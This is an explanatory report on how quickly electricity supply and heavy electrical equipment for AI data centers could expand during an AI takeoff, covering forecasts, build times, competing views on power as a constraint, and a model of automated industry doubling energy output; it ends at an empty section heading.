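# How fast power and electrical equipment for AI data centers can be built during an AI takeoff

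## What it takes to power an AI data center, and why it matters in a takeoff

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. After the computers, its main need is electricity. The largest sites now draw more power than a city the size of San Diego, so builders describe their size in gigawatts (GW). One GW is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each gigawatt depends on a chain of heavy equipment, including turbines, transformers and power lines, and the manufacturers have orders stretching years ahead.

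How quickly that supply can grow matters for any forecast of AI, and most of all in a takeoff, when AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI and, later, of expanding industry. A takeoff might cut the time to write software or design a chip from years to weeks, but a transmission line that still took six years to complete would delay everything that depended on it. Analysts disagree about how tight this constraint is. Some treat power as a hard limit, others expect it to cause months of delay, and a third group expects automated industry to double the world's energy output within a few years.

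### From the generator to the chip

In most power plants, hot gas or steam spins a turbine, which spins a generator. The electricity comes out at some 10,000 to 25,000 volts, too low to send far efficiently. Power is voltage times current, and the energy lost as heat in a wire grows with the square of the current. For the same power, raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the current to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth. A generator step-up transformer at the plant raises the voltage, and without one, a finished plant cannot send its power to the grid. Transmission lines carry the electricity from the plant to the data center's region.

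At the other end the voltage comes down again in stages. The typical American values here come from an explainer on gentic.news. A substation, a fenced yard of transformers and breakers, lowers the voltage from 115 or 230 kilovolts to 13.8 or 34.5. Switchgear, made up of breakers and switches, then routes power to each building and cuts off a circuit when a fault occurs. Smaller transformers lower the voltage to 480 volts. Batteries or flywheels supply power during the seconds between a grid failure and the start of the diesel generators. Distribution units feed the racks of servers, where power supplies convert the current into the form that chips use.

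Operators duplicate much of this. Most large American sites have spare components and several independent paths for power, according to the Institute for Progress' *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), and some designs give every component a full backup. A gigawatt of computers can therefore need well over a gigawatt's worth of transformers and switchgear. On-site generation, meaning power plants at the data center itself, removes the transmission line from the chain but leaves the switchgear and most of the transformers. Many sites combine the two. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on gas turbines at the site and add grid power as it grew, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the computing, money and energy behind AI.)

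The chain ends at the rack. One of Nvidia's NVL72 racks holds 72 AI chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and removing the heat takes more power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the chips use only about 40% of a site's electricity, with the rest going to other server parts, networking, cooling and conversion losses. People often confuse two measures of a site's power. IT power is what the computing hardware draws, while total facility power also includes cooling and losses and is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as large.

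### Gigawatts, gigawatt-hours and firm capacity

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of energy delivery, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is the energy that one GW delivers in an hour. Seattle uses about 9,000 GWh a year, which averages about 1 GW over the year's 8,760 hours.

Suppose a data center draws a steady 1 GW, or 24 GWh a day. A solar farm with a maximum output of 1 GW might average 25% of that over day and night, a share called its capacity factor, and so produce 6 GWh a day. Four such farms would produce as much energy as the data center uses each day, but none of it at nine in the evening. A 1 GW gas plant can cover the load at any hour apart from outages and maintenance, so nearly all of its capacity counts as firm capacity, which a grid operator can rely on when demand is highest. Without batteries, the solar farms have almost no firm capacity in the evening.

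Data centers rely on firm capacity because their load hardly varies through the day. Epoch AI estimates that AI sites use 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance, but the grid connection still has to be able to carry the full load.

### How much power AI uses, and the forecasts for 2030

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide could draw up to about 30 GW at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It counted the AI chips sold by the five largest makers, multiplied by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else. The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that every chip runs at full load at once.

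Individual AI data center sites have passed one gigawatt. In late November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), at 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, followed at 1,037 MW, and Stargate Abilene at 824 MW. The order changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from early November, still had New Carlisle first. It also lists planned capacity, with Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin on course to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch infers many of these numbers from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and thinks about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

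Since mid-2024, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, a 2.3-fold increase each year. The record for computing capacity, by a separate count from Epoch AI, has doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year. Together these rates imply that computing per watt has risen about 40% a year, which is also the rate at which Epoch finds AI hardware improving.

Forecasts for 2030 differ widely, partly because they count different things and partly because only some forecasters allow for shortages. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, covers all data centers worldwide and lowers its outlook to account for bottlenecks in chips, grids and power equipment. It published its main 2026 projection in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and Enlit World, an energy news site, reported the AI-focused part. The agency's World Energy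 Outlook followed in November. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* and Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* report figures from it.

Other forecasts start from chips or money. In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, the research institute of the American utilities, worked from chip production and capital spending, and did not model supply bottlenecks in detail. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) extended the trend for the United States. RAND, a policy research organization, assumed that chip supply would keep growing exponentially; its high-end number appears in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025). *The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected investment forward. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie ran one scenario in which today's bottlenecks persist, according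 to a summary by the American Public Power Association.

| Forecast | What it covers | Figure for 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEA, via Asianet Newsable and Tom's Hardware | World, all data centers | 1,000 TWh a year; about 240 GW of capacity, up from 120 GW |
| IEA, via Enlit World | World, AI-focused data centers | 465 TWh a year |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | World, AI only | Over 100 GW, of which over 50 GW in the US |
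| RAND, via ITU | World, AI only | Up to 327 GW |
| Ostrovsky | US, AI only | 100 GW if the trend holds |
| CSIS | US, generative AI only | 84 GW in the most aggressive scenario |
| Wood Mackenzie, via American Public Power Association | US, all data centers | 110 GW, or about 95 GW if bottlenecks persist |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is 1,000 GWh, so the IEA's 1,000 TWh comes to an average draw of 114 GW, a little under half of the capacity it expects. That is one reason its energy figures look modest beside other people's capacity figures. The IEA and Epoch are close on capacity. The IEA expects about three quarters of the 120 GW of additions, or 90 GW, to serve AI. Adding that to Epoch's 30 GW for the end of 2025 gives about 120 GW of AI capacity.

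The American forecasts are harder to reconcile with the IEA's. Wood Mackenzie expects US data centers to grow by 86 GW between 2026 and 2030, which would be over 70% of the capacity the IEA expects to be added worldwide. The starting points also conflict. Wood Mackenzie counts 24 GW in 2026, while CSIS cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study with roughly 40 GW in 2024. An industry projection of 774 TWh for China in 2030, reported in China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026), is incompatible with a world total of 1,000 TWh, because it would leave the rest of the world with less than it already uses. RAND's 327 GW is best read as the power that chip growth would require if nothing else limited it. Announced projects are also a poor guide to how much will be built. Wood Mackenzie found about 600 GW of American projects still looking for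 power, compared with 183 GW with signed construction or supply agreements.

Peak demand on the US grid was 745 GW in 2024, after more than a decade with almost no growth. The increases forecast for the US in the table would add roughly 7 to 15% to that peak within a few years. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects that the world's data centers will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, about 7% of global electricity demand.

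### Build times

A data center can be running in two to three years, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, but the fastest builders take less time. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, based partly on the companies' own projections, and xAI brought a first 140 MW site into operation in 122 days.

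Transmission takes much longer to build. A high-voltage line or a new substation takes about twice as long as a data center, and grid expansion plans can take 10 to 15 years, according to Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, an Italian account of the IEA's November report. Tom's Hardware reported a wider gap from the same report, with renewable plants taking one to five years and transmission works three to five times longer.

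Power plants can take months or a decade to build, depending on the type. Solar and wind farms are among the quicker ones, at one to five years. A large combined-cycle gas plant, which uses its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, typically takes two to three years, and buyers without a place in the manufacturers' queue must first wait for the turbines. Small gas turbines at the data center can run within months if the owner can get them. Nuclear plants are slowest. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years from first concrete to commercial operation, and the small reactors that technology companies have ordered will not arrive before the 2030s. A new plant also needs interconnection (the studies, contracts and construction that join it to the grid), for which CSIS gives a median wait of over five years for projects in 2023.

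These times overlap, so the longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path, determines the time to power, which is the interval from the decision to build until the site can draw its full supply. Suppose a building takes two years, a gas turbine three and a transmission line five, all started on the same day. Time to power is five years if the site depends on the line and three if it depends on the turbine. Halving the building's construction time doesn't help in either case. Ordering the turbine two years before choosing the site shortens the wait considerably if the site depends on the turbine, which is why developers now reserve equipment for projects that do not yet exist. Delay is also expensive, because Epoch estimates that the computing hardware for each gigawatt of server power costs about $30 billion, and newer chips surpass it within a few years.

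### Where power enters a takeoff

The first gains in a takeoff could come from software. If AI systems find a training method that gets twice as much out of each chip, the data center needs no more power than before. A developer can also move existing computers to research. Epoch and EPRI estimate that AI's power use is split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. If a company with that split stopped serving users, it could raise its research computing by half without more power, but it would lose the revenue from those users. How far software alone could go is disputed, because finding better methods requires experiments, which need chips. Ostrovsky notes that over the past few years, growth in model size has more than offset the savings from efficiency.

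A site that replaces its old chips with new ones can get more computing from the same power supply. If computing per watt improves 40% a year, the site gets about 2.7 times as much computing after three years. Chips added to the existing stock need additional power. By Epoch's multiplier, a million added chips rated at one kilowatt each require 2.5 GW, more than the planned final IT power of Fairwater Wisconsin.

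The power a training run needs equals the computing it uses divided by energy efficiency and by the length of the run. Epoch and EPRI expect the computing used in the largest runs to grow 4 to 5 times a year, efficiency about 1.4 times and run length 1.1 to 1.2 times. Taking the middle of each range, power grows by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8 times a year. They forecast growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, which would bring the largest run to between 4 and 16 GW by 2030, though they warn that supplying the upper end may not be feasible. If a takeoff made demand for computing grow faster than this, power demand would also grow faster unless efficiency improved faster too.

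Expanding industry would take far more electricity than running AI chips. The world used 28,200 TWh in 2025, an average of about 3,200 GW, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, which reports an IEA forecast. That is around a hundred times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could draw at full load. Building enough robots, mines and factories to double the physical economy would require another supply of that size, and in models of an automated economy it would be needed within years. The IEA expects world demand to grow by 3.6% a year to 2030, or about 1,100 TWh annually. At that rate, demand would take two decades to double. To double supply in five years, the world would have to add some 5,600 TWh every year, five times as much, and the factories that make turbines and transformers would have to expand before the plants that use them.

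## Two views of the next few years: power as a hard limit, or as a cost that adds months

Doubling the world's electricity supply would come later in a takeoff. For the next few years, AI companies depend on today's manufacturers, utilities and construction crews, and people disagree about whether this will limit how many AI chips the companies can run or only delay them by some months.

### The case for a hard limit

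The record for power at a single AI site more than doubles each year. Total American electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year for two decades, and the companies that supply it adjusted to a nearly flat market. *Build AI in America* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Anthropic expected a single training run to use a 5 GW data center by then. With several companies working at that scale, training would take 20 to 25 GW, and running the models for users would take about the same amount.

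Ordinary procedures are too slow to meet the 2028 date. By Anthropic's figures, new transmission lines take more than ten years on average, so work on a line due in 2028 would have had to start around 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. Even a site that needed no new line had to have its permits by 2026 to be ready by then.

McKinsey's *Powering AI* estimates that the US will be 30 to 55 GW short of generating capacity in 2030. The country has about 40 GW of spare capacity in plants that operators can turn up on demand, and developers have committed to build about 100 GW more. Owners will probably retire 50 to 75 GW of old coal and steam plants, which leaves 65 to 90 GW to meet about 120 GW of new demand.

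On this view, a buyer who offers double for a turbine may get another customer's place in line, but the factory makes the same number of turbines that year. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found that several large manufacturers, including GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy, were booked three to four years ahead on their main lines of equipment. Adding production takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy, for example, announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and does not expect to run it until 2028. Some parts are also scarce. Suppliers quote three to five years for one type of bushing, an insulating part inside large transformers. Elon Musk told Cheeky Pint, an interview podcast, that the limit on gas turbines is the specialized casting of blades and vanes.

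Elon Musk has put the hard-limit view bluntly. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that chip output was growing exponentially while, outside China, "the output of electricity is flat". He has a stake in this view, because he was arguing for data centers in orbit, which his company SpaceX would launch. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, drew on the same contrast when he said that "China is going to win the AI race", but it disputes the argument.

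Most people who call power the main constraint still think the US can overcome it. In "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called power "probably the single biggest constraint" on supply. He expected the largest training site to need about 1 GW in 2026, which was close, and 100 GW in 2030, over a fifth of American electricity production. He thought natural gas could supply even that, with about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. He estimated that a combined-cycle plant takes two years to build, but left out the wait for turbines, which is now longer than the construction. Anthropic also disagrees with those who call the buildout impossible, and proposed faster permits and grid connections to make it happen. Power will be a hard limit if governments, utilities and manufacturers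 carry on at their usual speed.

### How many sites are late

If late equipment often delayed whole sites, large numbers of announced projects would fall behind schedule. Many headlines in 2026 claimed that half of them had.

Most of those headlines trace back to the research firm Sightline Climate. *Data center outlook*, by its analyst Wang (2026), counted 777 large projects announced since 2024, totaling 190 GW. Developers had promised at least 16 GW worldwide for 2026, but in February only about 5 GW was under construction. Sites usually take 12 to 18 months to build, so Wang concluded that 30–50% of the year's capacity would probably be late. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was delayed. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributes the same finding to another firm, Currence, but every number matches Sightline's, so it adds no independent support.

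A separate satellite study by the analytics company SynMax, for the Financial Times, found that nearly 40% of American data center projects due in 2026 might not finish on time. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes delays of more than three months. One example was a 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle is building for OpenAI and had promised for the second half of 2026. According to a French account, *Des images satellites et prises par des drones révèlent d'importants retards*, images from early April showed six cleared plots and construction progress on only one. Oracle and OpenAI both said the work was on schedule.

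Knuhtsen and his colleagues dispute the larger claim. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a database of data centers and so competes with Sightline. Over six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent. From satellite images, they estimate that the two largest of these companies had more than 5 GW under construction. They attribute most of Sightline's missing gigawatts to developers who had announced a date without financing, a grid agreement or equipment on order.

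The two firms are largely measuring different things. Sightline's figure shows how unreliable announcements are, while SemiAnalysis's shows that projects with land, power and equipment mostly finish close to schedule. Completions fit SemiAnalysis's view better. Nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, a record, and Wang herself told Axios (*Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026) that 2026 was on track to beat it.

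Delays happen, for various reasons. The developer DataOne planned to finish a 50 MW building in New Jersey in four months but took ten or eleven. Late suppliers caused about two months of the delay, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took up much of the rest. Oracle's New Mexico campus slipped much further. It was going to run on its own gas turbines, but the plan changed to fuel cells after the turbines ran into trouble with air permits. Both need a new gas pipeline. The state refused a route across its land, the federal regulator opened a full review, and SemiAnalysis moved its forecast of first power from 2027 to 2029. When SemiAnalysis published that forecast, Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027.

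### Epoch's case for months

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that American electricity output stayed flat for decades because demand did. If utilities had been unable to build what customers wanted, prices should have risen, but after inflation they hardly changed in twenty years. The flat output is therefore weak evidence of how fast the US could build when buyers are willing to pay.

The article then adds up what could be available by 2030, against 100 GW of AI demand. (Epoch introduces 100 GW as an aggressive assumption, above its own range of 30 to 80 GW, though further on it calls the same number its best projection.)

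| Source of power | Epoch's figure to 2030 | What the figure assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gas turbines | Over 200 GW made worldwide | By 2028, GE Vernova makes 24 GW a year and Siemens Energy over 30 GW |
| Solar | 40 GW | The US keeps adding 40 GW of panels a year, and a fifth of that counts |
| Batteries | 100 GW | Additions continue at about 20 GW a year |
| Flexible load | 76 GW | Data centers forgo 0.25% of their yearly electricity at times of peak demand |

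The flexible-load figure comes from a Duke University study. Epoch also mentions geothermal plants, but mostly for the 2030s. Epoch doesn't expect the size of single training runs to be much of a problem either, since developers have found several gigawatt-scale sites quickly and could split a run between sites.

Epoch expects AI companies to pay extra to get power sooner. In a few examples from federal data, small aeroderivative turbines cost over 50% more than combined-cycle plants. But small simple-cycle turbines can take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for a large combined-cycle plant. Chips cost roughly ten times as much as power at a leading data center, so even at triple the usual price, electricity would cost much less than the chips. Epoch concludes that shortages will "likely add months — but not years" to construction.

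### What a year's delay costs

Owners of AI hardware have a strong incentive to get power quickly. The hardware for a site with 1 GW of server power costs about $30 billion. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author assume that the hardware loses all its value in three years. At that rate, a year spent idle waiting for power loses the owner about $10 billion, or $830 million a month.

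With cooling and losses the site draws about 1.3 GW, or 11,400 GWh a year at full load. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fairly typical price for American industry, the annual bill is $0.9 billion. That is about an eleventh of the yearly cost of the hardware, which agrees with Epoch's ratio. At triple the price the bill is $2.7 billion, an extra $1.8 billion a year.

- Paying triple for one year, until a cheaper supply arrives, costs as much as 2.2 months of delay.
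- Paying triple for the hardware's whole three-year life costs $5.5 billion, as much as six and a half months of delay.

An owner should therefore readily pay triple, even for three years, to avoid a full year's wait, but not to avoid a wait of a month or two.

The $10 billion applies when the chips have already arrived. A company that sees the delay coming can send them to another site, or order later and get a newer generation, and then it loses only the profit it would have made that year. That profit could be much larger than $10 billion in a race between AI developers, or close to zero if customers are scarce. A larger problem is that the calculation estimates only what a company would pay for early power, while whether anyone has early power to sell depends on the equipment.

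### Epoch's sum against the evidence of 2026

The gas figure needs the largest correction, because turbine makers sell worldwide. Epoch notes that American customers provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens Energy's. The two companies' targets imply roughly 112 GW and 134 GW of turbines, respectively, from 2026 to 2030. At those shares, about 72 GW would go to the US. Grid planners count around 80% of gas capacity as firm, which leaves 57 GW from these two makers for all American customers, including utilities replacing coal plants. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and smaller makers would add to that, and AI companies could outbid foreign buyers.

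Getting equipment in time has also become harder. A buyer who joined a three-to-four-year queue in mid-2026 would get equipment in 2029 or 2030, and would still have to install it. Amory Lovins, a physicist and longtime advocate of energy efficiency, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (May 2025) that gas turbines were sold out for more than six years. So a company without a reservation can't count on a large new turbine before 2030, whatever it pays the factory, unless it takes over another buyer's place in the queue.

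The 40 GW of solar is firm only when backed by the table's batteries, so the batteries do not count separately. Adding it to the 57 GW of gas gives 97 GW for the whole country. AI alone needs 100 GW in Epoch's scenario, although some of that is already running, and the retirements McKinsey expects would remove another 50 to 75 GW. Epoch's sum therefore probably falls short without flexible load. Adding all 76 GW of flexible load would make up the difference, and even half would cover the lower end of McKinsey's shortfall. But McKinsey reports that data centers have shown little willingness to cut their AI work, because the computing is worth far more than the electricity. The price-of-delay calculation suggests they may change their minds if accepting cuts for a few dozen hours a year gets them a grid connection a year earlier, because the extra year is worth much more than the lost computing.

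Many developers now plan to build their own power, as Epoch advised. By mid-2026 they planned 189 GW of gas generation at American data center sites, about double the total at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). That equals about four years of GE Vernova's and Siemens Energy's planned worldwide output, though other makers would supply part of it with smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor, who compiled the figures, said it was "nearly impossible" to tell the realistic proposals from the rest.

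Epoch's argument is persuasive for single companies but weaker for the national total. The best-funded developers will pay to jump the queue, take over reservations or buy less efficient machines, and for them a delay of months looks about right. But when one developer outbids another for a turbine, the other developer waits longer, and total capacity in 2028 or 2029 depends on factories that manufacturers have mostly already planned.

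### The doubt about demand

Both views assume that AI companies will want the power, but Lovins thinks the demand forecasts are far too high and could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars of unneeded construction. As a precedent, he cites a 1999 claim by the American coal industry that information technology would use half of the country's electricity by 2020. Senior officials believed it, and investors lost money on hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. Data centers of all kinds now use 4–5% of the country's electricity. He also argues that AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year, which makes any forecast of its electricity use unreliable.

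Many of the requests that utilities receive are speculative. McKinsey found that applications to connect large loads add up to nine times the data center demand it expects in 2030, partly because developers apply in several places and build wherever they get power first. After American Electric Power's Ohio utility began charging large customers under stricter terms, its list of requests fell from 30 GW to 5.64 GW. Texas's grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests in April 2026, nearly five times the state's record demand. There are also signs that growth in planned projects is slowing. Developers added 25 GW to their American project plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before, according to a Wood Mackenzie report described in Fortune (Munis 2026).

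Speculative requests don't show that the remaining demand is weak, since McKinsey excludes them and still predicts a shortage. Growth since Lovins's paper is also evidence against his view. He estimated that AI drew an average of about 3.3 GW worldwide in 2023, while Epoch's upper estimate for the end of 2025 is 30 GW. Epoch measures capacity and Lovins measures average use, but that difference can't explain most of the ninefold gap. He may still be right about the 2030s, when McKinsey also expects growth to slow.

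Even if Lovins is wrong, such doubts slow supply. A turbine or transformer factory has to earn back its cost over decades, while AI chips last about three years and AI companies rarely commit to buying power equipment beyond their current plans. Turbine makers remember the early 2000s, when they expanded for a boom in electricity demand that collapsed and nearly bankrupted some of them. Expanding too much could bankrupt a manufacturer, while expanding too little leaves it with a full order book and good margins. Prepayments of 10–15%, now standard for on-site power systems, hold a place in the queue but don't pay for a new factory.

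AI companies could take on that risk themselves. The essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site estimates that the three largest turbine makers expect $100 billion in turbine sales over five years, while their total capital spending is about $5 billion a year. If AI companies offered $200 billion for the same turbines, the extra money would cover twenty years of that capital spending. Generation would rise from about 7% of a data center's cost to 14%. Lovins proposes guarantees for a different reason. He wants developers to back their promised electricity payments with bonds or insurance so that other customers don't have to pay for unused plants. His rule would also help manufacturers tell which orders came from projects likely to be built.

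### The cruxes

Five disagreements do most of the work in separating a hard limit from a delay of months.

- How much factories expand before 2030. New production takes two to three years to start, so a decision in 2027 gives extra turbines in 2029 or 2030. If manufacturers hold back, higher prices mostly change which buyers are late.
- Whether data centers accept cuts at times of peak demand. This is the largest term in the American version of Epoch's sum, and nobody has tried it at anything like 76 GW.
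- How much of the planned on-site generation can get fuel and permits. New Mexico shows that a site can escape the grid queue and then wait two years for a pipeline.
- How much power AI will want. Epoch's sources could plausibly support 50 GW of American AI in 2030, and 100 GW with flexible load. Epoch also mentions estimates of around 250 GW, which would need far more equipment than anyone has planned. A takeoff would push demand up, unless better software replaced some of the extra computing.
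- How early companies know what they need. In the example on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, companies plan for 30% annual growth in spending but want 40%, and end up about 20 GW short in 2030. A sudden takeoff would open a wider gap, and companies would have to fill it with equipment they ordered before it began.

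## The view that automated industry could double energy output within a few years

Companies would have to rely on equipment they ordered before a takeoff until factories could make more, and today factories take two to three years to expand. Some of that time depends on people, who have to design, build and staff the new plant. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has calculated how fast industry could grow if AI systems and robots did all of this work. In his 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, American energy output doubles about four years after full automation and doubles again about two years later.

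### How fast an economy could copy itself

Binder starts from input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. For example, one entry gives the dollars of electricity that go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder's summary for general readers, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do.) That projection is good evidence that the tables can predict how much steel or power an economy needs, but weaker evidence about how fast an economy can reorganize.

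Imagine an economy with a single industry, which uses machines to make machines. Every dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and energy, plus 10 cents to replace worn-out machines, and requires a stock of machines worth 67 cents. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining 40 cents buys new machines, and the stock grows by 0.40 ÷ 0.67, or 60% a year. This is the maximum self-reproduction rate, g. Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries at once, using tables from 2017:

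x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every industry's yearly output. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and energy used up, D gives the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B gives the stock of equipment and buildings. John von Neumann showed how to find the largest yearly growth rate g at which all the industries can grow together, and only one mix of industries reaches it. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g, or about 1.15 years when g is 0.6.

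Binder replaces workers in the calculation with robot bodies at $30,000 each and the data centers to run them. He then adds other costs one at a time.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | g at today's operating hours | g with factories running around the clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor is free | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Robots and AI computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Mining and fossil fuels get more expensive | 0.51 | 0.70 |
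| Equipment and buildings take time to finish | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The around-the-clock column allows for maintenance and other unavoidable stops, and even its last row gives a doubling time of about two years. In the series, making robot bodies and AI computing both ten times as expensive cuts the growth rate g from 0.56 to 0.33, which lengthens the economy's doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. Binder nevertheless writes in his summary that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

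In an economy growing at these rates, machinery would make up 17% of output, up from 1.1% in the United States today. Primary metals would rise from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. The economy would have to build up these industries before it could grow at its maximum rate, which is why the first doubling of energy takes so much longer than a year.

### The first doubling

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder first estimates the length of this transition with a toy model. Investors put a share f of today's GDP, Y, into a fully automated sector every year. That sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the rate g on top of what investors add:

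dK/dt = gK + fY

Starting from nothing, and treating the existing economy as constant, its capital after t years is

K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Let v be the capital-output ratio, the dollars of capital behind each dollar of yearly output. Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the whole existing economy, which happens when K = vY. Y then cancels, and the time to the first doubling is

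T = (1/g) ln(1 + g v / f)

Binder puts the upper limit for f at about 13%, the share of American GDP that now goes into physical capital such as buildings, equipment and housing. He gets a doubling time of about five years at that limit and about twelve years with only 0.1% of GDP. The round values of 0.6 for g and 3 for v give similar results of 4.5 and 12.5 years. Investment has little effect because f is inside the logarithm. Cutting it to a tenth adds at most 3.8 years, since the automated sector soon supplies nearly all the investment for its own growth. The result is more sensitive to g. Halving g to 0.3 raises the doubling time from 4.5 to 6.9 years, even with 13% of GDP invested.

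The toy model's growth rate (g) of 60% a year is not quite consistent with its ratio of capital to annual output (v) of 3. A sector that grows 60% a year from its own output must produce at least 60 cents a year for each dollar of capital, but a v of 3 means it produces only 33 cents. Binder takes v from the whole economy, which includes houses and shops that an automated sector would not need. With a v that matches g, the first doubling takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5, so the toy model overestimates the first doubling time.

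The fuller model follows 71 industries separately. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to invest, while household consumption stays at today's level. The planner's best strategy is almost the same whether it ultimately wants electricity or shoes. It builds up the fast-growing mix of industries first and switches to the final product late. Binder uses the output of utilities (suppliers of electricity, gas and water) to measure both energy and the economy's overall size.

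| Utilities output, relative to today | Free labor, today's hours | Robots at estimated cost, today's hours | Robots at estimated cost, around the clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

At today's hours, the second doubling takes less than half as long as the first because the economy already has most of the machinery it needs by then. Robots are not much of a constraint. Their number passes 20 million around the fourth year. Binder compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. At his figure of 1 kilowatt each, 20 million robots would draw 20 GW, which is small compared with the load of the smelters and factories they would work in.

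Utilities grow more slowly than the other key industries for two reasons. First, energy is already a large part of the economy, so the planner has less to divert toward it. Machinery and metals are such small parts of today's economy that the planner can double them within months by giving them a larger share of steel, parts and construction. Second, power plants and grids need a lot of capital for each dollar of yearly sales. A machine shop can soon make machines worth as much as the ones it uses, while a power plant takes far longer to earn back its cost.

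Running industry around the clock saves almost two years, but some of that gain probably comes from existing power plants. In Binder's data, American utilities run at 73% of capacity, so they could generate more with no new equipment. Much of this spare output is available at night and in mild weather, when demand is low. It would help a data center only if the data center or other customers could cut their use when demand peaks.

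### Construction delays and saving

The doubling times in the table assume that a new factory or power plant starts work as soon as someone pays for it. Binder thinks robots working day and night could finish most structures in about half a year and install equipment in about five weeks, for an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years. This delay raises the 2.4-year doubling time to about four years. He also limits the share of GDP that the economy invests, because people would want some of the new wealth for themselves. The figures below show the years until utilities output first doubles, assuming around-the-clock operation.

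| Largest share of GDP invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

One extra year of delay adds about three years to the doubling time. The delays accumulate because the economy has to build machine tools before turbine factories and turbine factories before power plants.

American private investment is now about 18% of GDP, so even the 30% row requires a large shift away from consumption. Binder expects competition to push investment up. For example, if two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, it would have half the other's output after two years. He finds that scrapping houses, shops and offices for their materials would save at most a few months, because most are in use and the rest contain little that a factory needs.

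### Why a solar grid would grow more slowly

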